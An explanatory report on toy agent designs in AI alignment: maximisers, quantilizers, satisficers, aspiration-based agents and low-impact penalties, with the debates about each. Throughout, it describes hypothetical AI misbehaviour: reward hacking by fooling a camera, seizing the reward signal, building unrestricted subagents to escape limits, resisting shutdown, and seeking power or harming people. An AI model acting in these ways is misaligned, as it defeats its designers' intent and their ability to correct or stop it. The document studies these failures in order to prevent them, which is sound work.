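# Toy agent designs in AI alignment: what became of them and how their value is judged

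## What a toy agent design is, and where such designs were published

A quantilizer is an artificial agent that ranks the actions a person in its place might take by how well each should serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, presented the idea in February 2016, hoping that such an agent would outperform a person without taking the strange shortcuts that a search for the single best action can find.

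A toy agent design, or sketch, is a short, simplified description of how an artificial agent might choose its actions. The quantilizer is one example. Researchers reason about such designs to show that some danger is avoidable or that an attractive fix fails, and nobody expects to build them as they stand. They began to appear around 2010 in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Some grew into formal research, while others failed at the first good objection.

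A toy agent design centers on a decision rule, which states what action the agent takes given its beliefs and goals. The design usually doesn't specify how the agent formed its beliefs or how much computation it needs to choose an action. *Unbounded analysis*, an undated article on the method, distinguishes two kinds of unrealistic assumption. A design may give the agent more computing power than any physical machine could have. It may also place the agent in an unrealistic setting, where it knows its environment perfectly, can simulate all of it, and acts in an environment that does not change while it decides. The article reserves the term "toy models" for settings that are unrealistic enough, though many designs make both kinds of assumption.

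The usual defence of such designs is an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play it perfectly by searching every legal continuation. No computer could ever finish that search, but the description established what kind of work a chess program has to do. A practical program, Deep Blue, first beat the world champion in 1997. *MIRI’s Approach*, a post explaining the institute's research, concludes that anyone who cannot say how to program a task on a computer the size of Jupiter is probably not ready to program it on a real one. Its example is a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with diamond. Nobody knew how to write that program even with unlimited computing power, because nobody knew how to make a program find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world.

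Critics test a design by argument, since there is no code to run. They describe a situation in which the rule, followed to the letter, picks a bad action. This only works if the rule is exact, which is why one early specification, AIXI, had so much influence. AIXI is an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It is uncomputable, but its rule is exact. So when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal (an episode described in *Unbounded analysis*), nobody could answer that they had meant a different rule.

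*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) collected results about AIXI and related agents. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several classes of such agents would take over their own inputs, much as rats in the 1950s pressed a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by human users would try to replace them with a more reliable source of reward. Hibbard then gave three conditions under which an agent avoids taking over its inputs, one of which is that its goal refers to its internal model of the world. Nobody had built these agents, so the arguments about them could contain unnoticed mistakes that a running program would expose.

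### Expected utility and the maximiser

Most designs share a small vocabulary, and one example is enough to introduce it. Suppose the designers of an agent ask it to make ten paperclips. They write this down as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number: 1 if at least ten paperclips exist at the end of the day, 0 if not. The agent cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, so it scores each action *a* by its expected utility, the utility of every outcome *o* weighted by the probability that *a* leads to it:

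EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

With a utility of 1 or 0, this sum is the probability that ten paperclips exist. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this rule, written "arg max" in mathematical notation, as the simplest model of optimisation. AIXI is an instance of it.

Capping an agent's utility does not necessarily limit the effort it puts into a task. For example, an expected utility maximiser might get its maximum utility of 1 for making at least ten paperclips. To use invented numbers, making ten and stopping might succeed with probability 0.99, since one clip could be bent or miscounted. Making twenty might raise that to 0.9999. Making a thousand, buying extra cameras to recount them and locking the door so that nobody can take any might raise it to 0.9999999. The maximiser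 chooses the last plan despite the minute gain, because it compares only expected utility, and its utility function includes no penalty for using wire, spending money or locking out staff.

Maximising a score is hardly a problem in a weak agent, which has few possible actions, all of them unremarkable. People worried about maximisers because a more capable agent has more possible actions, and one of them may score slightly better than the rest while doing enormous harm. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer, gives the example of a maximiser that trades shares for profit without regard for whether it crashes the market. Being switched off also tends to score badly, because the agent can then do nothing more towards its goal, such as recounting the paperclips it was told to make.

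### Proxy utility and Goodhart's law

So far the agent has been able to see how many paperclips there are. A real agent would have a camera and some counting software, and its score would be whatever the software reported. That score is a proxy utility, an approximation of what the designers want. If the agent tapes a photograph of ten paperclips over the lens, the proxy utility is 1 but the true utility is 0. Scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

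Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once somebody starts optimising it. A proxy can be written as V(*a*) = U(*a*) + E(*a*), where U is the true value of action *a* and E is the error. An agent that picks the action with the highest V selects for both high U and high E. If U and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the expected true value of an action that scores V is V/2, and the other half of the score is error.

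That case is fairly benign, because searching harder still raises the true value, only more slowly than the score. It is more worrying when the error is small for nearly all actions but huge for a few odd ones, like the photograph. Then a weak search works well, but a strong search finds the odd actions and the true value collapses. MIRI was working on how to get the benefit of some search without the collapse. At an August 2016 workshop, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, participants tried to build a formal model of Goodhart's law from which "mild optimization" would follow.

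### Subagents and reflective stability

One obvious response, adding a restriction to the maximiser, can fail because a capable agent can act on the world, including the computer it runs on. A paperclip agent limited to a kilogram of wire might rewrite its own code. It might also write and run a second program with the same goal but no limit on wire, while staying within its own kilogram.

That second program is a subagent, another agent that the first one builds or starts and that need not share its restrictions. Demski and Garrabrant describe how the problem can arise without any intent to evade a rule. An agent that wants to save the world may decide it needs money and start a subagent that cares only about money, and the subagent may then wreck the world to get more. Subagents can also arise by accident when an agent searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to contain other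 agents.

A restriction therefore needs to be reflectively stable. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or change its own code, it only chooses designs that think the same way in that regard. His example of a failure is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set target. A satisficer will approve a copy of itself, but it may also approve a maximiser, which can be expected to reach the target too.

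Even an undesirable goal can be reflectively stable. A utility function that counts only paperclips is reflectively stable, because a paperclip maximiser builds only other paperclip maximisers. *Preference stability*, another article on the theory of such agents, explains why goals tend to last: an agent that understands how its code affects the world has reason to protect its utility function and to build only agents with similar ones. It has no comparable reason to protect a restriction that lies outside the utility function and interferes with maximising it. Many of the objections that defeated toy designs rest on this difference. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) turns the point into a formal requirement that an agent designed to let its operators shut it down must pass the shutdown behaviour on to every subsystem it creates.

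### Where the designs appeared

Authors could publish a toy design in several places, and these differed a good deal in what they asked of one.

LessWrong, a group blog that opened in 2009, had the loosest requirements for publishing a design. Anyone could post, readers voted, and the typical response to a sketch was a comment describing how it would go wrong. A later thread, *Wireheading traps*, for example, took only a few paragraphs and included no definitions. The post proposed giving an AI one action that is nearly impossible for a weak system, easy for a dangerously strong one, harmless to everybody else and worth more than anything else the system could do. The example was carving a rude message into Mount Everest. An AI that grew too capable would carve it and have nothing left to gain. A reply pointed out that an AI with long-term goals would then want to protect the carving, possibly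 by killing anyone who might erase it. Another commenter suggested rewarding the carving together with an immediate shutdown, but conceded that the AI might still pursue this instead of its proper task.

MIRI wanted a more mathematical venue than LessWrong, and late in 2014 one of its researchers, Benja Fallenstein, opened an invitation-only forum. In her opening post, *Welcome!*, she noted that this sort of research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong. She promised, among other things, to present a formal model of an existing proposal for agents that do not resist shutdown, describe its problems, and offer a new variant that avoided them but "may introduce others; we don't know yet!" The forum opened to the public on 18 March 2015 (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). *Welcome, new contributors!* (LaVictoire, 2015) listed self-modifying agents and "abstract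 properties of goal systems" as welcome subjects and "non-technical philosophizing" as unwelcome.

An earlier wording also excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. In the LessWrong discussion *New forum for MIRI research*, a reader objected that this would shut out attempts to develop informal ideas and might encourage "cargo cult formalization", meaning work that looks mathematical but lacks the substance. The objection was fair, since a toy design nearly always starts as an informal idea, and the organisers rewrote the line.

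The AI Alignment Forum replaced MIRI's forum on 29 October 2018 and took over its archive. According to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018), every post there also appeared on LessWrong, and members could promote good LessWrong posts to the forum. Each post had a separate score from the forum's members, so readers could distinguish specialists' opinions from those of the wider readership. The forum published both sketches and theorems. *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts by the forum's third anniversary.

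MIRI's research workshops were much smaller. Four people attended the first, on 11–18 November 2012 (MIRI, 2013). The institute's list of workshops runs to July 2018. Most of the early ones dealt with logic and self-reference. Agent designs became prominent in 2016, with sessions on penalties for side effects in August and on quantilizers in December. The workshops suited ideas that a few specialists could state precisely within days. At the December 2013 meeting, participants began writing up their results before they went home, and *Results from MIRI's December workshop* lists seven short reports, which it describes as being in a "somewhat dirty form".

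Researchers presented toy agent designs to an academic audience at workshops attached to the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Corrigibility* appeared at the 2015 conference in Austin, Texas. Taylor presented her quantilizer paper in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016, in a workshop on AI, ethics and society. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists her talk after others on morality for robots and the design of ethical systems, so she could not count on her listeners already sharing MIRI's assumptions. Papers for this audience had to be self-contained, though the standard was lower than for the main conference. Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016), in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, describe the workshops as an informal setting suited to exploratory research.

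### Four outcomes

This report sorts what became of these designs into four categories, which can overlap. A design is *formalised* if somebody has defined it exactly and then proved theorems about it or run experiments on it. It is *refuted* if somebody has shown that it fails at its own aim, for instance because the restricted agent would build an unrestricted one. It is *absorbed* if people now use the idea under another name. This is the hardest to establish, because two methods can look alike without either having come from the other. It is *dormant* if nobody followed it up, which may mean that it was bad or only that people were busy with other work. Formalisation often leads to refutation, because critics can test an exact definition more easily than a vague one.

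A refuted design can still be useful. *Unbounded analysis* recommends turning each failure into a new requirement, and gives an example from work on agents that build successors. The easy solution is an agent that simulates its successor exactly and checks what the successor would do. But an agent can only do that if it is larger than its successor, so every generation would have to be weaker than the last. The solution was worthless as a design, but its failure showed that a better one would need a way for an agent to trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot foresee, and researchers went to work on that. Soares and colleagues published *Corrigibility* in the same spirit. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements for a shutdown button, so they wrote down the requirements and left the problem open for others.

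## Satisficers: agents that stop at good enough

A maximiser will put any amount of effort into a tiny improvement, so an obvious fix is to let the agent stop once it has found a good enough action. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people in economic life improve their position only until it satisfies them. He called this "satisficing", as opposed to optimising. Simon provided no formal model, as Berrada, Bossaerts and Ugazio point out in *Investments and Asset Pricing in a World of Satisficing Agents* (2024), so anyone who wanted to build on the idea had to decide exactly what a satisficer does.

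Somebody selling a house may accept a decent offer because waiting for a better one would probably cost more than it would bring in. That seller is still a maximiser, but one who counts the value of time. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical critique of satisficing, reserves the term "genuine satisficer" for someone who would stop even if the time saved had no other use. AI designers need genuine satisficers, because an agent that stops only when searching is no longer worth the time will search for longer on a faster computer.

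### The argument that satisficers become maximisers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the standard objection on LessWrong in October 2011. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, starts with an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and it is content. It has no need to make more or to keep recounting. The trouble starts if the agent can rewrite itself, because of this inequality:

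E(*U* | an agent maximising *U* exists) ≥ E(*U* | an agent satisficing for *U* exists)

The inequality is nearly true by definition. If both agents have the same abilities and beliefs, the maximiser always takes the best option and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. A commenter suggested that a satisficer could also do better by making modest demands that nobody bothers to resist. But a maximiser that foresaw resistance to larger demands would make modest ones too, so the satisficer gains an advantage only if others can tell the two apart.

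Armstrong then applies the inequality to self-rewriting. A satisficer with a plan that reaches its target could instead turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self, which would do at least as well and so also reach the target. This is valid, but it only shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer. Armstrong adds that rewriting itself may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan, but the agent as he defined it has no preference for easy plans, so ease matters only if its search happens to find them first. His conclusion that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers is therefore stronger than the argument supports. The weaker conclusion is still a problem for a safety design, because nothing in the satisficing rule stops the agent from becoming a maximiser.

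A commenter asked why a satisficer that was already doing well enough would become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that the change might let it reach a target it would miss as a satisficer. He had no example, but a commenter called BruceyB gave one.

Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that after a win she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Before the toss, her expected utility as a satisficer is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 to get 10, and her expected utility would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

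The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the target. With a target of 8.5 or less, Sally could stay as she is, and with a target above 9, even a maximiser would fall short. The example also assumes that she takes the first acceptable prize. If she instead chose at random between the two prizes, she would average 9.5 after a win and 8.75 overall, which is still below 9.

Another reply was that Sally doesn't need to rewrite anything. If she chose a whole strategy before the show instead of one move at a time, she could resolve to refuse the first prize. Armstrong accepted this but thought it made matters worse, since a satisficer that chooses strategies would already behave like a maximiser. His conclusion is a little overstated. As a commenter noted, when several strategies reach the target, such an agent can choose among them by some other rule, so it has to act like a maximiser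 only when no other strategy would reach the target.

### Capping the expectation or capping the outcome

The most useful objection in the thread concerned where to put the cap. Armstrong's agent in effect has the score min(E[*U*], 9): it works out the expected number of paperclips and ignores any excess over 9. A commenter thought E[min(*U*, 9)] more natural. This rule caps each outcome at 9 before taking the average, so paperclips beyond the ninth never count for anything. The two rules agree about safe bets and disagree wildly about long shots:

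| Option | E[*U*] | min(E[*U*], 9) | E[min(*U*, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 paperclips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An agent that caps the expectation is indifferent among all three, even though the last will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that caps the outcome picks the first. It also has no reason to rewrite itself on the game show, because 10 paperclips count as 9 and its expected utility is 8.5 whether it holds out or not. BruceyB's example therefore depends on capping the expectation.

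Capping the outcome, however, makes the agent a maximiser, which the design was meant to avoid. E[min(*U*, 9)] is an ordinary expected utility with a bounded utility function, so an agent maximising it has the same reason to lock the doors and recount as the ten-paperclip agent had. One commenter proposed penalising any excess, so that the agent would want exactly nine paperclips. Armstrong answered that it might then take over the universe to build ever better ways of checking the count.

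Armstrong had also tried to design an agent that must keep its expected utility above the target in the future as well as now. He thought such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because its expected utility could never fall without new information. One of his critics eventually agreed that, under either definition, satisficers are maximisers or quickly become them. It is doubtful that agents that cap the expectation become maximisers quickly, for the reason given above, but neither definition yields an agent that reliably does a modest job and stops.

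### Which acceptable action?

A satisficer may have millions of acceptable actions, some of them terrible, and its rule doesn't determine which one it takes. Armstrong at first replied that maximisers have the same problem when two actions tie, though exact ties are rare. By March 2015, after revisiting satisficers at a research retreat, he saw this as the main difficulty. In *Defining a limited satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015), he observes that people picture an agent that makes the minimum effort and leaves the rest of the world alone, but that nothing in the definition ensures this. One commenter wrote that if making ten paperclips and making ten paperclips while killing everyone both reach the target, the agent may take whichever action its search finds first.

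Another commenter on that post made the search order part of the design. A satisficer then has a function *u* that scores solutions, a threshold *u*₀ and a sequence in which it considers solutions, and it takes the first one with *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*₀. It is well behaved if the sequence runs from little effort and harm to a lot. An agent asked to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far. This design makes the agent's behaviour definite and is close to what people mean by "satisficer". But someone now has to specify a measure *n*(*x*) of effort and harm, and all the safety comes from that measure, because the agent is in effect minimising *n*(*x*) subject to *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*₀.

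Armstrong tried to describe a harmless satisficer without listing harms. He considered what difference it would make to other agents, each maximising some unrelated goal *v*. If the satisficer has little effect on the world, these agents should gain almost nothing by taking it over or trading with it. They should learn little about the future from knowing it exists, and should expect about the same value of *v* whether or not it does. The satisficer, whose own goal is *u*, should also give little help to an agent maximising *u* and put up little resistance to one minimising it.

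A commenter objected to the last condition, arguing that a satisficer with a fixed target does little while it is above the target, but will use everything it has to get back if an opponent pushes it below. Armstrong agreed that this was the behaviour to avoid and said the target should not be fixed. People choose a target after looking at how hard the task is, and he wanted the agent to set its own target in the same way.

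A companion post, *Creating a satisficer* (2015), has a maximiser design a satisficer for *u* that other agents will accept, where those agents care about *v* and very slightly about *u*. Jessica Taylor, who presented the quantilizer the following year, restated the proposal in a comment as a search for a satisficer that gets close to the maximum of *u* while probably leaving the expected value of *v* almost unchanged. She then asked whether maximising *u* under such a constraint is safe. This "satisficer" is now a maximiser with a limit on its side effects, and its safety depends on whether that limit works.

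### Agents that aim at a range

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) proposes a different repair, which is to rule out expected utility that is too high. A satisficer maximises *g*(E[*U*]), where *g* is 0 below the target and 1 at or above it. The problem arises because *g* never falls as E[*U*] rises, so whatever a maximiser does is also acceptable to a satisficer. Armstrong replaces *g* with a function *f* that falls again when E[*U*] gets too high, for example one that is 1 when E[*U*] is between 4 and 6 and 0 everywhere else.

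Such an agent can make circular choices, which no utility function can produce. Suppose it has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and one is removed at random, with equal probability, before it chooses. One acceptable policy is to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, because its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is inside the range. The opposite circular policy also gives 5. Each of the six other policies that always make the same choice from a given pair differs from one of these two in a single choice, which moves the expected utility by 5/3 or 10/3 and takes it out of the range. So this agent does not generally turn into a maximiser of *U*.

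However, it can do so for particular ranges. In a related post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong has the agent draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep one as its utility. If the agent must bring its expected utility close to ½, it can choose at random. If it must come close to ⅔, always taking the larger number is a good policy, since that number is ⅔ on average.

Armstrong himself pointed out a worse failure, which is that the agent can mix an extreme plan with a useless one. If taking over the world would make success certain and doing nothing would make it impossible, tossing a coin between the two gives an expected utility of 0.5, which falls within a range of 0.4 to 0.6. In the comments he conceded that the design wasn't really any better than a satisficer. The agent may also have reasons to stay ignorant. If it needs its confidence in some claim to be between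 0.4 and 0.6, it should avoid watching a video that would settle the matter. One commenter suggested restricting the variance as well as the expectation, which would at least exclude the coin toss.

### Turner's power-seeking results

In a November 2021 post listed in LessWrong's *Satisficer* index, Alexander Turner argued that satisficers tend to seek power even without building or becoming something else. His satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that reach its target. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) presents the general theory and introduces it with the video game Pac-Man.

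In a simplified version of the game, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser dies in the two where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

A satisficer with a target of 3 is as likely to die as the maximiser. In every assignment, two outcomes reach the target, and the satisficer picks one of them at random. Death is one of those two in four of the six assignments, and the satisficer then dies half the time. Averaged over all six, its probability of dying is 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3.

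Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Let *A* be a small set of outcomes and *B* a larger one. Suppose that for every setting under which the agent favours *A*, there are *n* rearrangements under which it favours *B*, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, the agent favours *B* under at least *n* times as many as it favours *A*. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that greedily takes the best-rewarded first move has five moves available. At least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards lead it to favour one of the other four moves as lead it to favour "down". Having power means being able to reach more outcomes, so *B* is typically the set that requires power. The theorem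 does not cover an agent whose choice is the same under all settings.

The mathematics is simple and the result is broad, but its practical importance depends on how well a count of utility functions predicts the one designers will choose. Designers don't assign utilities by shuffling labels, and they may choose one of the minority of utility functions that favour *A*. The theorem is most worrying if they have little idea of what they are specifying. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results of this kind do not establish what the case for catastrophe needs. Even if power would be useful for many goals, an agent may not pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, for example, but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. His main target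 is the 2021 model of optimal agents that Turner and Tadepalli extended, but the gap he describes certainly exists in the Pac-Man example, where "power" means not being eaten.

Turner has become more critical of the theorems too. A footnote in the 2022 paper already warns that reward shapes a network during training but need not be what the trained network pursues. He has since said that the earlier work on optimal policies got this badly wrong and that the 2022 paper also gets it wrong, though less badly. He now thinks the usual worries about utility maximisation are subtly misguided, though he still likes the mathematics and considers the 2022 paper more applicable to realistic agents. The result does show that lowering a satisficer's target gives no protection by itself. To avoid the counting argument, a design needs some preference that stays fixed when its goal changes, such as a bias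 against drastic actions.

### Aspiration-based designs

A group led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has taken the idea of aiming at a target further than anyone else. Heitzig and Clément Dumas published a first version, based on reinforcement learning, in October 2023. In its project, SatisfIA, the group rejects satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective for which more is better. The group instead gives its agents an "aspiration", a value or range that some quantity should reach, such as warming of between zero and two degrees without a fall in global GDP.

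*Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the second post in the project's sequence, describes the simplest version, in which an agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target *E*. The agent uses a model of its environment to compute *V*min and *V*max, the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from its present state. If *E* lies between them, the agent can trivially meet the target by maximising with probability (*E* − *V*min)/(*V*max − *V*min) and otherwise minimising. Armstrong's 2017 design failed because of this same coin toss. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

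The group's algorithm spreads the compromise over the individual steps:

1. For each action, find the range of expected totals that remain possible after it. Set the action's own aspiration to *E*, or to the nearest end of the range if *E* lies outside.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration is at or below *E* and another whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average aspiration equal to *E*.
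4. Take the action and see what happens. Set a new target at the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's aspiration had in the action's range, and repeat.

Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If it walks, it is sure to arrive, so its expected total can be anything from 3 to 6. If it takes the bus, it arrives in time with probability ⅔, so its expected total can be anything from 2 to 4. If it stays at home, it gets 0. The aspirations for the three actions are therefore 3, 2.5 and 0. If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples when it does, so its expected total is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

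The robot might also pick the bus, whose aspiration is exactly right, and take it with certainty. If it reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, which is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, just as 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. It meets this target by buying six apples with probability ¼ and three otherwise. With a ⅔ chance of arriving, the expected total is again ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

The post proves that this always works if the model is correct and the target is feasible. Each random choice preserves the expected total, and so does each rescaling, because it is linear. The guarantee holds whichever two actions the robot picks in step 2. The group wants to use this freedom for safety, by preferring actions that do well on separate criteria.

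*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mix, for at most one euro each. A commenter had suggested in 2011 that an agent with many targets would be safer, because it would find it hard to meet them all while ruining everything else people care about. Armstrong replied that two targets can always be merged into one by satisficing on whichever quantity is further behind. This is stricter than meeting both targets in expectation. If the targets are nine apples and nine pears, a coin toss between twenty apples and twenty pears meets both in expectation, because it yields ten of each on average, but the agent always ends up with none of one fruit. The aspiration-based agent may accept that coin toss,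 so Dima and colleagues propose favouring actions that keep the variance low.

Their other criteria include staying close to a trusted default policy and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunction or on purpose. They advise against strictly optimising any of these, because the agent would then still be a maximiser, with an imperfect safety score as its target. Instead, the agent should only lean towards better scores and otherwise choose at random. They compare this precaution with quantilizers.

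Aspirations remove one of the satisficer's faults, because an agent that must hit a target exactly is not free to maximise. But the target quantity may still be a proxy. For example, a robot that judges its stock of apples by camera can meet its target with a photograph of apples. The guarantee also does not prevent the agent from starting a maximising subagent, as long as the expected total matches the target. The safety criteria would have to prevent that.

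The published tests mostly concern how much computation the method needs. Dima and colleagues ran it on randomly generated environments with two actions at each step. The number of reference policies the agent has to compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and they conjecture that this holds more widely. Preliminary experiments also suggested that, with a single quantity, an agent without an exact model could learn what it needs by reinforcement learning. These results make the method look computationally practical, but they don't show whether its agents cause less harm than maximisers. SatisfIA plans to gather evidence on that by simulating the agents in small test worlds. Dima and colleagues issued a slightly corrected version of the paper in February 2025. The project's undated website describes a team of about fifteen part-time volunteers who are looking for funding.

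## Low-impact agents: penalising side effects

After concluding that satisficing was unlikely to work, Armstrong tried to penalise side effects directly. He asked LessWrong's readers for mathematical tools that might help in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012).

Armstrong started from the observation that a superintelligent AI's goal is the most important fact about the future. If the AI is going to tile the universe with smiley faces, it hardly matters who becomes the next US president. Conversely, he reasoned, if an AI has little impact, its goal shouldn't matter much, and a world containing it should look much like a world without it. He wanted to quantify the difference between the two worlds so that designers could subtract it from the AI's utility.

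In Armstrong's example, one AI writes the source code of a second, which then makes paperclips in an open factory. The first AI's utility rises with the number of paperclips up to a thousand and then stays flat. The code travels along a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it, so the first AI can compare its forecasts for a world where the code gets through and one where it doesn't. No two such worlds match atom for atom, so he suggested grouping worlds that agree on a very long list of measurements, such as every country's GDP and the number of lolcats viewed each minute.

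A commenter replied that the AI would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects, and that a huge penalty over the state of the world seemed an "obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power". Armstrong's post contains a partial answer. The AI should estimate the probability of an outcome in each world before taking the difference. A hurricane it cannot foresee is about equally likely in both worlds, so it adds nothing to the penalty. But this protection weakens as the AI gets better at forecasting, because it then has more effects to cancel.

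### Measuring impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned the request into a paper, which Armstrong shared more widely in May 2017. Their agent maximises

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* is the utility of its task, *R* is a penalty for impact and *μ* sets the penalty's weight. The task utility has an upper limit that is easy to approach, while the penalty has none, so the agent can't make up for an enormous impact with enormous success.

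"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes measuring an agent's impact against a world in which it never turned on. The signal that starts the agent passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If *X* is the event that the signal arrives, the agent's impact is the difference between the world given *X* and the world given not-*X*. The paper also proposes sealing the agent in a box so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running. Otherwise, people's reactions to a working AI would count as impact too.

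The paper offers several ways to measure the difference. One is to pick billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is a complete set of values for these variables, the penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any one set:

*R* = max |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | not-*X*)|

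The hope is that no agent could gain much power without disturbing some of the variables. Taken literally, the formula is too weak, because with billions of variables, any exact set of values is extremely improbable in both worlds. The largest difference in probability could stay close to zero even if the agent shifted every variable, as long as the exact result was hard to predict. Adding up the differences, as Armstrong had suggested in 2012, would avoid this problem.

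Another measure is how much the expected values of a large collection of other utility functions depend on whether the agent was switched on. Machine-learning researchers later adopted a version close to this. A third treats impact as detectability, on the reasoning that a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace at all probably had very little impact. It measures how much of the evidence available fifty years later an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the agent had run. (The printed formula makes the penalty equal to this amount, which is backwards, because an agent that leaves traces everywhere can be detected from little evidence.) Armstrong and Levinstein also considered comparing only the general shape of the two forecasts, but admitted that an agent might produce a thoroughly optimised world with a similar shape.

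All of these count only foreseeable effects. Suppose the agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein want this to count as low impact, because any small event could have done the same. Arbital's article *Low impact* warns that this approach might permit an agent to release poison as long as the agent doesn't know who will be hurt.

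The weight *μ* is also hard to set. The obvious procedure is to start with a weight so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it in small steps until the agent does something useful. But a million steps might have no effect, and the next might skip the safe range. There may be no safe range if the mere news that the AI had done something would change the course of AI development.

### The asteroid example

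An agent allowed to have only a small effect on the world seems useless for anything important. In their most ingenious reply, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that can deflect it. A single low-impact agent would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth would have a very large impact. So they use two agents, Alice, who supplies the *x*-coordinate, and Bob, who supplies the *y*-coordinate.

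Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob's starting signal failed. In those worlds the *y*-coordinate is wrong and the laser misses whatever she does, so she can give the correct *x*-coordinate with almost no impact. Bob gives the correct *y*-coordinate for the same reason. In reality both agents are running, and the laser hits. The scheme works only if neither can observe the other. If Alice were a robot and met Bob, she would have to explain his presence while still assuming that his signal had failed, and according to the paper her behaviour would then be undefined.

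Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* that designers who have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid don't need Alice and Bob. They can give the problem to a safe "math oracle", an AI that only answers mathematical questions. She added that if they want the AI to work out the physics itself, asking for the "correct x coordinate" can be dangerous, because the AI may exploit an unintended way of influencing the world. A reply in the LessWrong thread pointed out that the asteroid was only meant to illustrate how two uncoordinated AIs can minimise impact. That is fair, but it doesn't answer her second point, which applies to any task whose physics the designers can't write down.

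Armstrong had already admitted a related gap when he presented an earlier version of the example in *High impact from low impact*. Alice could create a subagent that behaves nicely if Bob is off and "completely crazily" if he is on. Her penalty only covers worlds in which Bob is off, so it would not stop her.

### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

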